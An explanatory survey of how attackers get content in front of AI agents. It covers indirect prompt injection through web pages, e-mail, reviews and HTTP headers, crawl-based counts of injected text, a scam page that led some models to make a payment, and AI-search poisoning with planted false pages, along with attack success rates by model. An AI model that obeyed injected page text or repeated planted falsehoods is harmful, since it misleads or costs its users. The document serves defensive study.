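# How attackers get content into an AI agent's field of view

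## What an AI agent reads and who can write it

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside material and takes actions for a user, such as opening web pages, sending messages or running code. Much of what it reads comes from people the user has never met. To answer a question, it may read a hotel owner's listing, a guest's review and a stranger's e-mail. Some people put content in these places to mislead or redirect AI systems that read it, and this is broadly called adversarial content. The best-known kind is indirect prompt injection, which is text that someone places in material an AI system will read so that the system treats it as an instruction.

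Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, credit the programmer Simon Willison with coining "prompt injection" in September 2022. At that time the attacker was the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its developer's rules. A few months later Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described the indirect form, in which the attacker puts text where the chatbot is likely to read it, without using the chatbot directly. The user was now the victim. They demonstrated the attack on real products, including Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Brodt and colleagues point out that the indirect form also works at a larger scale, because one doctored page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

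### How an agent assembles its input

A language model has one input, a sequence of tokens (numbered fragments of text). Before each step, the software around the model builds this sequence from everything the model should take into account. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first prompt contains, in order, a system message, descriptions of the available tools, the developer's instructions, notes on permissions and the working folder, and the user's request. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. System ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant.

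The model then either answers or requests a tool call, such as running a command or opening a file. The software carries out the call, appends the result to the list and sends the whole list through the model again. A single request can set off hundreds of these rounds. In Bolin's example, the agent opens a project's README file, and from then on the file's text is in the same list as the user's request. The new item records which tool call produced it but has no field for who wrote the file.

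Labels do exist, but they do little to constrain the model. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), attributes many security weaknesses of these applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website's database runs a visitor's input as a command. David C argues that the comparison has limits in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can send a database the command and the visitor's input separately, and the database will then never run the input. A language model has no such division and predicts the next token from all the text so far, so David C doubts that developers will ever fix prompt injection as completely as they fixed SQL injection.

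Experiments on the models' internals support this. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to detect which role a model assigns to a piece of text. They used identical passages under different role labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When the researchers then put text that sounded like a user under the label for tool output, the models mostly represented it internally as the user's, despite the label.

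Models can lose track of where one text ends and another begins even when nobody is attacking. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models 300 editing jobs in which the user pastes a text and then types a casual remark below it. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. An extra blank line did not help, but markers around the pasted text cut the rate from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8, from 29.3% to 3.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers brought all three rates to zero. These results are encouraging, but the errors put the user's words into the document, and nobody was trying to defeat the markers. For attacks, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*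 (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

### Whose words go into planning a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan four quiet days in Lisbon in May, for under €700, around the meetings already in their calendar. Nobody in this example means any harm. The agent starts with its developer's instructions and the user's request, then reads other material to plan the trip.

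| What the agent opens | Whose words it takes in |
|---|---|
| The user's calendar | The user, and anyone whose invitation reached the calendar |
| The inbox, to find a flight booking | The airline, friends, shops, anyone who has the address |
| A page of search results | The owners of the listed pages, and advertisers |
| A travel blog | The blogger, and readers who left comments |
| A hotel's page on a booking site | The booking site, the hotel, past guests, advertisers |
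| A friend's shared document of tips | The friend, and everyone else with editing rights |

By the time the agent proposes a hotel, dozens of people may have contributed to its input, and the user picked very few of them. The booking page alone mixes first-party content from the site's operator with third-party content from hotels, guests and advertisers. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) warns of almost the same case, in which an agent researching a vacation encounters misleading content or harmful instructions in a review or a comment on a listing.

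*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) presents a defensive design for web agents and names commenters, reviewers, forum users, third-party sellers and advertisers as the possible attackers on a site that is itself trustworthy. Their text remains untrusted whether the agent reads it on the displayed page or gets it through the site's programming interface, because the same people wrote it. The design also assumes that the site's operator is honest. That seems fair for a large booking site but less so for the open web, where *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) traced about four-fifths of the injected texts it found to the sites' own operators.

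### Four conditions for harm

Before any placed content does harm, four things have to happen:

1. Placement: someone puts the content where an agent might look.
2. Retrieval: the system selects it, out of everything available, to put before the model.
3. Conversion: it survives the change from page, e-mail or file into the model's input.
4. Action: the model acts on it.

To place content where a model will read it, an attacker needs what NIST calls "resource control", the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model takes in while it is running. This is trivially easy for many channels; for example, anyone can publish a web page.

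Getting hostile text retrieved is harder, and researchers long skipped this step. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier tests began with the text already in the model's input. When Chang, Bao and colleagues planted ordinary injected text in 11 standard document collections and asked natural questions, the retrieval systems never selected it. They also showed that an attacker who works at the problem can get past this barrier, so the result applies to careless placement and is not a reason to rely on retrieval as a defence.

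How often a model follows text injected into a web page depends on the page representation, the form in which the page reaches the model. A system may give the model plain text, the full markup, the server's raw response, or a structured snapshot taken after a browser has rendered the page. The choice matters because about 70% of the injected texts that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in parts of a page that browsers never display. They gave 13 models 100 of the affected pages in each of the four forms and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on full markup, 1.1% on snapshots and 0.2% on raw responses.

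The low figures for markup and raw responses make those formats look safer than they are, because these long inputs exceeded some models' capacity and between a fifth and a quarter of the runs ended in errors. Only 3.5% of snapshot runs failed, so the gap between 3.9% and 1.1% looks real. That gap could arise because the hidden text drops out before the model reads anything, or because it arrives with structural clues that give it away. All of these results come from summaries in a controlled test, where the models had no tools to misuse.

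*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), on methods for detecting injections, distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction from the success of an attack, two events that many discussions conflate. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so injected text that reaches the model may still achieve nothing. But Brodt and colleagues note that reaching the model may be enough if the text asks for something the model would ordinarily do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. OpenAI says most of the attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses.

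The main subjects here are placement, retrieval and conversion. They depend on platforms, search systems and file formats, and therefore on decisions that people other than the model's developer can make.

### Instructions and false information

A hotel owner who wants the agent's recommendation can write an instruction addressed to AI systems or falsely claim that the hotel has a sea view. The false claim contains no instruction, and it is the sort of text the user wanted the agent to read.

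This limits what any separation of instructions from data could achieve. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* describes the aim of such research as a model that can read untrusted content for information without giving that content any control over its goals, permissions or use of tools. Even a model that did this perfectly would still report the sea view, because it would still take information from the content.

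False information and instructions also differ in what an attacker can gain from them. False information mostly distorts the answer to the user's question, so that the user ends up in a worse hotel, for example. An instruction can make the agent start a different task altogether. In OpenAI's vacation example, the possible harm ranges from a wrong recommendation to stolen credit card details.

In practice, attackers often combine the two. According to OpenAI, the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people. They wrap a request in a plausible false story. Filters that classify inputs as malicious or ordinary usually miss these attacks, because detecting them means recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues noted that chatbots repeat unreliable claims from the web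 in a confident tone, and that users may rely on a chatbot more than they would on the original page. If an agent acts on such a claim itself, for example by making a booking, a person may never read it.

### Waiting for a reader or choosing one

Other people's content reaches an AI agent through delivery channels, which Greshake and colleagues divided into passive and active in their first account of the problem. In passive delivery, the content stays where it was posted, such as on a web page, in a social media post or in a code repository, until a system finds it through a search or a visit. In active delivery, the attacker sends the content to a particular person, for example by e-mail or calendar invitation.

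Web pages and e-mail present an attacker with different difficulties. An attacker who publishes a page does not know who will visit, and the page has to be retrieved ahead of everything else on the subject, but it can then reach any number of readers. An e-mail requires an address and reaches only one mailbox, but the attacker can tailor it to the owner. Getting it retrieved may then take almost no effort. If the user tells the agent to go through this morning's mail, the agent will read the message along with the rest. If the user instead asks about a topic, the message has to compete with the rest of the mailbox, and the barrier that Chang and colleagues measured applies again.

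Reviews and support tickets fall between direct messages and web pages. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), which covers chatbots that look up documents before answering, contrasts an attacker who publishes a page and relies on retrieval with one who submits text through a legitimate form that feeds a company's knowledge base. A support ticket goes to a chosen recipient, the company, but once it is in the knowledge base, the chatbot retrieves it as it would a web page, when a customer asks a question that matches it.

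### Why the channel matters

The channel determines who can write to an agent and what they need to do so. Anyone can send an e-mail, but placing an advertisement takes money and usually an account that someone can trace. The money, time, accounts and risk of exposure involved in getting one piece of text to the model therefore vary widely, even between sentences that look identical once they arrive.

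The channel through which text arrives also determines whose authority it seems to carry. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, says an agent should give the most weight to instructions from the developer, then the operator who deploys the agent, then the user, and the least to the environment, which includes every web page and message. In Chu's view, most agents implicitly trust the environment far more than this ranking warrants. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the same failure as an authority mismatch, where outside content steers the agent although its source has no right to direct it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* attributes the model's implicit trust in retrieved text to its arrival by a path the system itself controls, which may be one reason for this failure. Text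 can also borrow authority from where it appears, as when a review carries a well-known booking site's name or a shared document carries a colleague's.

David C describes a design rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. A designer can apply this rule without judging whether a given text is hostile, because it depends only on who can write to the channel. Any past guest can write on the Lisbon hotel page, so an agent under this rule would have to give up access to the user's credit card before reading the reviews.

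## Web pages with text addressed to AI agents

Khodayari and colleagues made the best count of how often people leave text for AI agents on web pages. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

### How common it is

Running a language model over a billion pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for phrases. They collected typical wordings from papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, then swapped in synonyms to produce 3,963 search phrases. The search also matched many innocent pages, because a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same sentences as an attack. Two reviewers therefore checked the matches, handling near-identical ones as a group, and kept those that served as instructions to a machine. In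 the Common Crawl sample, they kept 12,075 of 27,860 matches. These were on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million, across 285 hosts.

The paper's headline total of 15,387 confirmed cases is larger because it adds results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers used them to look up servers that already matched their phrases, so these cases help describe what people write but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

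Eight per million is a lower bound. The search missed text inside images, most text in languages other than English and any wording nobody had thought to look for. It also could not find false information, such as a hotel owner's made-up claim of a sea view, because it contains no telltale phrase to search for.

### Who wrote it and how long it stayed

Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl cases, third-party contributors 17.6% and ordinary users 1.8%. These shares change when hosts are counted instead of cases.

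| Who placed the text | Cases | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operators | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Third-party contributors, such as job advertisers and sellers | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

More than half of the operators' cases were in HTTP response headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before each page and that browsers do not display. One operator can produce thousands of cases with a single setting, while a visitor's comment usually affects one page. Visitors wrote few of the texts, but they account for more than a quarter of the affected hosts, where agents can encounter such text even if the operator is honest.

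Affected sites were less common among the 10,000 most popular domains and most concentrated between ranks 100,000 and 1 million. In job listings, shopping and web hosting, however, rates were elevated even on some popular sites. An agent that opens only well-known pages should therefore encounter less of this text, but a crawl cannot measure how often agents open the affected pages.

Most of the texts are copies. Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 cases into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the cases. The most common template, on 373 hosts, is a request for random numbers instead of an answer. Another appears on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts, which looks like a server configuration copied many times. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 report for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani treats shared wording across sites as a sign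 of organised tooling. That may be true of some cases, but people who copy a joke from each other's websites also produce shared wording, and Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in their much larger collection.

To see how long the texts last, the researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already carried injected text three months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 65.8% a year earlier. This method overstates how long the texts last, because it starts from pages that still had them in October 2025 and misses those that were added and removed before then. When the researchers reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the texts written into the body of a page were gone, for example because a listing had expired or a form had changed. Text in a server's settings probably lasts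 longer, because it isn't tied to a listing that can expire and few people look at it.

### What the text asks for

Khodayari and colleagues assigned purposes to all 15,387 cases, and one text could have several.

| Purpose | Cases |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by asking for nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
| Exposing AI bots | 3,096 |
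| No clear purpose beyond overriding the task | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Obtaining data | 13 |

Of the 13 texts written to extract data, nine targeted the model's hidden instructions and four targeted secrets such as access keys. Another 157 texts, which the researchers counted under disruption, contained commands such as one to delete a database.

The researchers class data protection and bot exposure as defensive, and disruption as offensive. I would be cautious about that division, because the disruptive texts mainly target crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect pages in bulk. In one of the paper's examples, a request for random numbers comes with a warning against training AI on the site. Many people who ask for nonsense probably want to spoil a scraper's data. If so, the defensive share is much larger than it appears in the table.

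Employers and job candidates both address text to AI systems. Some employers use a line in a job advertisement or application form to ask any AI system to include a particular phrase, so that they can spot automated applications. On their own pages, some candidates ask AI screeners for top marks. The collection contains 48 of these candidate texts, on 23 hosts.

Few of these texts are meant for people. Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in a browser and found only 236 texts that a visitor could see. Hiding words from readers is much older than language models. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes white text on a white background as a search-ranking trick from 25 years ago.

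### What stripping a page removes

A browser uses a page's styling rules to determine which words to show. Many AI systems instead use a text extractor, a simpler program that keeps the words and discards the rules. The AI system then receives text hidden from human visitors in the same form as the visible text.

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a September 2026 test that used an invented council web page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions to AI systems. Four reached the model as ordinary page text, and the extractor dropped the other two because they were in parts of the page that it does not treat as text. Saxton then asked about the bins through three setups, one of which could run commands and send e-mail. All three answered correctly, reported the four instructions as untrusted and carried out none of them. The test used one page and one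 person's home system, so it illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about rates.

In a summary test of 5,200 runs by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs on stripped text but only 1.1% on markup or snapshots. The researchers attribute the difference to signs of where a passage sat, such as in a comment or an element that the page never displays. A model can use those signs to treat the passage as suspect, and markup and snapshots preserve them while stripping removes them.

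The 3.9% may be too low for injected text that reaches a model. Stripping removes headers and comments, so some of the 100 injected texts probably never reached a model from the stripped pages, and each of those runs would have counted as a success for the model.

The 0.2% for raw responses is too low, because a model that fails on a long input cannot obey anything in it. Leaving out the failed runs raises that figure only to about 0.3%, and the markup figure from 1.1% to about 1.4%. Even these corrected figures are probably a little low, because the small models failed most often and were also the most compliant.

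Compliance varied widely between models. Three small models, with at most about 8 billion parameters, accounted for 50 of the 81 cases. On stripped text, they followed the injected instruction 8.0% of the time. Across 800 runs, the two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, complied 5 times and pointed out the injected text about a quarter of the time. In six runs across the whole test, a model identified the instruction but followed it anyway.

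### Agents that could spend money

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026 by the security company Zscaler, tested an agent that could take actions rather than only summarise pages. Zscaler's researchers had found a page posing as documentation for a Python software library. Its operator had filled it with search keywords so that a developer's agent looking for the library might find it. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the routine fix for an error and pointed to a payment page. The page also showed the same offer openly to human visitors.

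The researchers gave their agent a browser and a payment tool with no spending limit, in a closed environment with no real money, and ran it with 26 models. Four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result is not comparable with the 3.9% from the summary test, because it counts models rather than attempts and because the missing spending limit favoured the attacker as much as possible. It does show that text on a real scam page can get an agent to complete a payment.

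Zscaler's claim of "measurable real-world impact" goes further than its evidence. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the page had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum the page requested. The page also accepted cards, and those payments leave no public record, so the wallet alone cannot show whether anyone paid that sum. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the price may have been set low to stay below fraud alerts and an agent's usual spending limit.

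Zscaler's second case was a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling AI systems to treat the copy as the official site. When the researchers also supplied the real DeBank page, none of the 26 models accepted the copy as official. GPT-5.4 accepted the copy when they supplied other sources but left out the real page, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. The injected text was the same each time, so the outcome depended on what other sources the model was given.

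### What Google and the security companies found

In April 2026, Google published its own search of several monthly Common Crawl snapshots. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They sorted the remaining texts into pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, search promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and two malicious categories, data theft and file destruction. The malicious categories together grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

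Most of what Google found was crude. Its example of attempted data theft looked like a website author's experiment, and the researchers saw few signs of the stronger methods that security researchers had published in 2025. They expect the number and quality of attacks to rise as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. By August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) was reporting that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

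The security companies describe a more advanced threat. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, says attackers are actively weaponising injected text. It draws on telemetry, the data collected by a security company's own systems. The most common purpose was to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The last category includes a scam page with text aimed at an AI advertisement checker. Unit 42 grades each case by the action requested in the text, so a one-line order to delete a database counts as critical, although Unit 42 shows no agent that obeyed it. Google examined the same sort of command and judged it unlikely to work.

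Sewani's report covers ten live pages that Forcepoint's systems had flagged. One contains instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through a payment link, and Sewani concludes from the exact amount and steps that it is a weapon ready for use. Another has instructions in its source code, labeled as a joke about AI. Sewani suggests the label could be cover in case somebody inspects the code, but the instructions could equally be a joke. Sewani also writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but the report's evidence is the text of the pages, and it includes no record of an agent acting on that text.

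The cases in these reports also overlap. The $5,000 page appears in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's. A supposed running-shoe blog appears in both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's, and Zscaler's researchers connect it to the same GitHub account as the fake Python library. That account had ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. Adding up the reports' cases would count some pages twice and make one operator with many sites look like several operators.

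In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, written for the company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) searched only the headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot, for text addressed to AI systems. Of the 7,959 sites with such headers, 7,271 only pointed agents to another resource, usually llms.txt, a file that a site's owner writes to guide language models. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Signals Corps then scanned the llms.txt responses of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

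Andrews also tested three Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, they noticed the planted headers and did not act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs. A user could easily include that instruction when setting up software, and it gives the user's authority to whoever controls the server.

### Why the counts differ

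| Source | Where it looked | What it counts | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot | Confirmed instructions, with the pages and hosts that carry them | University and independent researchers |
| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | Growth of the malicious group | Developer of the Gemini models |
| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | Shares by purpose and method | Seller of network and AI security |
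| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry | Ten chosen pages | Seller of web filtering |
| Zscaler | Sites its researchers found | Two campaigns | Seller of cloud security |
| Andrews | Headers in a tenth of one snapshot | Sites | Seller of security for AI agents |

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Google separates deterrence from malice, whereas Khodayari and colleagues count both as prompt injection and sort them afterwards. The Common Crawl study found 285 hosts and Andrews found 30 sites, but the Common Crawl study covered over five times as many pages and included text in the body of the page. The difference in visible plain text is harder to explain. It accounts for 37.8% of Unit 42's cases, but only 236 of 15,387 (1.5%) for Khodayari and colleagues. The samples differ, and the meaning of "visible" may too. Khodayari and colleagues checked what a person would see in a browser,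 while Unit 42 seems to have classified how the author wrote the text into the page.

Crawls also miss some injected text. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. It records only what a server sends to its own crawler, so a site that shows injected text only to particular AI agents would appear to have none. Andrews found no site doing this, but 139 sites took a step it requires, sending a header that recorded whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. Telemetry could catch some of what a crawl misses, but outsiders cannot examine it or learn what share of pages it covers.

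Four of the six publishers sell protection against the attacks they describe. Unit 42's article lists the relevant products, and Forcepoint says that its own service blocks the ten pages. This commercial interest matters most where a report interprets intent. The publishers' evidence that the texts exist is good, since anyone could have opened the pages, but I give less weight to words like "weaponised" when the page might be a prank. Signals Corps also has an incentive to overstate the threat, which makes its finding that most header injections are pranks easier to believe.

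### Site owners who want to keep AI out

One of Sewani's ten cases is a website with a hidden notice. The notice tells AI systems that the copyright owner forbids them to answer questions about the page, and suggests a poem instead. Sewani calls the person who wrote it an attacker and the notice a denial of service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers the same ten cases and describes this one as fairly innocuous.

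The argument for Sewani's view is that the notice affects the wrong person. It applies equally to a company collecting training data and to someone who asked an assistant to explain the page, and that person gets a refusal or a poem without learning why. Some owners go further than refusing. Google found a site that lures agents to a page of text that never finishes loading, and Unit 42 found one that combines a message against scraping with commands to wipe and crash the reader's machine.

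Owners can reply that the page is theirs and that they have already tried asking agents to stay out. The usual way to ask is robots.txt, a file that states which parts of a site automated visitors may open, but Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents do not consistently follow it. Owners can also point out that adding text to refuse agents gives them no access to anyone's data or money. Unit 42 largely accepts this, and rates harmless anti-scraping text as low in severity and not malicious in intent. However, its list of indicators of compromise, the addresses that security teams use to spot or block threats, includes a personal site where the only recorded problem is a low-severity request for endless repetition.

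Khodayari and colleagues do not blame either side. They argue that the web needs a machine-readable, enforceable way to state access preferences, which would give site owners less reason to write to the model directly.

It seems better to judge text addressed to AI agents by what it asks for than by who wrote it. An open request to leave a page alone is similar to robots.txt. Such text can also be protective. Unit 42's article, for example, begins with a note asking agents to treat its examples as educational. An order to delete files is an attack whatever its author thinks of scrapers, because it would affect anyone whose agent opened the page. Hidden refusals and requests for nonsense fall between these cases. They are adversarial because they are meant to redirect an AI system, but the harm is usually a bad answer, and the grievance behind them may be fair. An agent can tell the user that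 the owner objects and not follow the page's instructions, without deciding who is right.

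## Search results and the ranking of pages in AI search

For most questions about the open web, a search system chooses the pages that an AI agent reads. ChatGPT's search and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's ordinary results, both work this way. They find many pages, read some of them and write a single answer.

### From a question to an answer

If the Lisbon traveller asks for a quiet hotel near the centre, the tool first decides whether to search. Lily Ray, a search consultant, explains in Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* that ChatGPT can answer some questions from its training data, and that its cheaper models do so more often because searching costs money.

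If the tool does search, it writes its own queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about the latest cancer drugs for a certain target. ChatGPT might send a search partner a short query with the year added, read the results, and then send a narrower query about one drug and a conference. Search Engine Journal reports that Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said on a podcast that Google's AI features break a complex query into several, retrieve results for each and combine them. The hotel question might turn into searches for quiet districts, central hotels and reviews of particular places.

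A search engine then returns a ranked list for each query. In the set-up described in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), each list has up to ten results. The agent gets each result's address, title and short summary (the snippet), and often text from the page as well. Ranking matters most at this stage. Google tells website owners that its AI features retrieve pages through its core ranking systems, so a page that is ineligible for ordinary search results cannot appear in its AI answers either.

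Most retrieved pages are not cited. Suganthan Mohanadasan, whose figures Ray reports, tracked 57 ChatGPT conversations in July 2026. ChatGPT retrieved 3,554 pages and cited 110 of them, or about 3.1%. He used one account in Dubai and asked mostly about software, so the share may differ for other users, places and topics.

A site's reputation affects both how its pages rank and whether an AI system searches it. Google generally ranks a new page as if its quality matched the rest of its domain. ChatGPT now often restricts a search to a single trusted site, such as that of a government agency or a manufacturer. David Konitzny of the analytics company Peec AI found this restriction in about 0.3% of ChatGPT's queries before GPT-5.6 became the default model and about 23% afterwards. Chris Long of the consultancy Nectiv found it in 64% of the queries he collected through OpenAI's API. ChatGPT also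 retrieves more pages than it used to but cites fewer sites. According to Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT Search*, the number of sites cited per answer fell by a fifth when the default model changed in March 2026.

Relevance helps a page get into the search results, and it can also influence the model that reads them. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, confirmed an earlier finding that text influences models most when it closely matches the user's question, even if the text is false. A page's position in the results may matter less. Chen and colleagues moved planted pages between the top, middle and bottom of the results for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and found no significant difference.

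### Questions that few pages answer

If nobody else has written about a subject, a single page that matches the question can come first under almost any ranking system, whereas a new page about the best hotels in Lisbon has to outrank thousands of established ones. The model probably has nothing in its training data that contradicts the page, and a second search will not turn up another account. The attacker then has to do little more than write one web page.

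Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested this in February 2026. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which has little traffic. It claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology journalists and ranked him first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. The others on the list were invented people and real reporters who had agreed to appear. The test relied on false information and needed no instructions to an AI system.

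Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Google's Gemini copied his text almost word for word in the Gemini app and in AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, but Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude was more discerning or just slower to pick up the story.

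The choice of subject made the experiment easy. Gizmodo found that Google's data showed almost no searches for it, and Futurism points out that the trick depends on questions a model cannot answer from its training data. A rival's failure fits this explanation. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the champion of a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool still named Germain. He thinks his claim had the advantage because the BBC's article and several blog posts had already repeated it, although the BBC had said it was untrue. This is only one failed attempt, but unlike Germain, Notopoulos had to compete with existing pages.

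Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo later found that Google's overview no longer named any journalist as a champion. ChatGPT, when pressed, attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source. It is hard to tell how much the companies had changed, because by then the tools could also find news articles explaining the hoax. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police officers who hula-hoop. Google's AI Overview still presented it as fact when Scientific American's interviewer searched for it during their conversation, which suggests that the underlying weakness remained.

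Companies use the same weakness to sell things. Germain found AI answers that repeated a cannabis brand's false claim that its sweets had no side effects. Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies offering gold retirement accounts drew on promotional press releases. Many people ask about these subjects, but most of the pages that answer such specific questions probably come from sellers. The number of independent pages on a question may therefore matter more than how often people ask it.

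ChatGPT's preference for trusted sites should make this kind of influence harder. Ray believes OpenAI introduced it partly to keep out spam, though she accepts that it may also save time and money. The preference can help only if a trusted site has the answer and the model has the site's correct address. Ray describes cases Malte Landwehr found in which ChatGPT restricted its search to an address that the company in question did not own. Some trusted sites also publish what strangers write. ChatGPT often searches Reddit for opinions, and Ray reports that Reddit now flags about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in a crackdown on people trying to influence AI answers.

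### Tests with planted pages

Early experiments showed that planted text can change a model's choice once the model reads it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, describes a 2024 test by Pfrommer and colleagues in which injected text raised a page by about three ranks in a Perplexity search model. The researchers supplied the page addresses, so the pages did not have to appear in search results first. Nestaas and colleagues increased the rate at which AI systems recommended an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. These products have changed since then.

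Other researchers have planted text in document collections instead of on web pages. Chen and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, in which a few added passages were enough to produce a false answer the attacker had chosen. The passages still have to be retrieved, and the ordinary injected text in the tests by Chang and colleagues failed at that step.

CORE, a newer attack from 2026, moved its target product to first place at high rates across four families of models. According to the survey, the models were given a fixed list of ten products, always with the target in last place. The result shows that a model can reorder a list badly, but not whether an attacker's product would get onto the list.

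Chen and colleagues tested 13 models that could search repeatedly before answering, a setup closer to a real search agent. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and saved real Google results for them. They then replaced the first result, or the first three, with fabricated pages promoting a product or service. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final answer recommended that product or service.

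| What the researchers planted | Average success across 13 models | Highest for one model |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A hidden false statement | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A misleading snippet with a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| A page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three seemingly independent pages that agree | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A false authority and two pages citing it | 37.2% | 75.0% |

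Planted instructions almost never worked, but false evidence often did. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise and refuse commands, which does not help when a page makes a claim instead. Agreement between sources was especially persuasive. With Gemini 3 Flash, one planted source succeeded 39% of the time, two succeeded 55% and three 77%. Repeating the same source made little difference.

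The choice of model mattered even more. Across all the attacks, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the planted product 31.4% of the time, GPT-5.4-mini did so 0.8% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GPT-5.4-mini also judged whether the attacks had succeeded, including those on itself, but its verdicts matched a Claude model's on a sample of cases.

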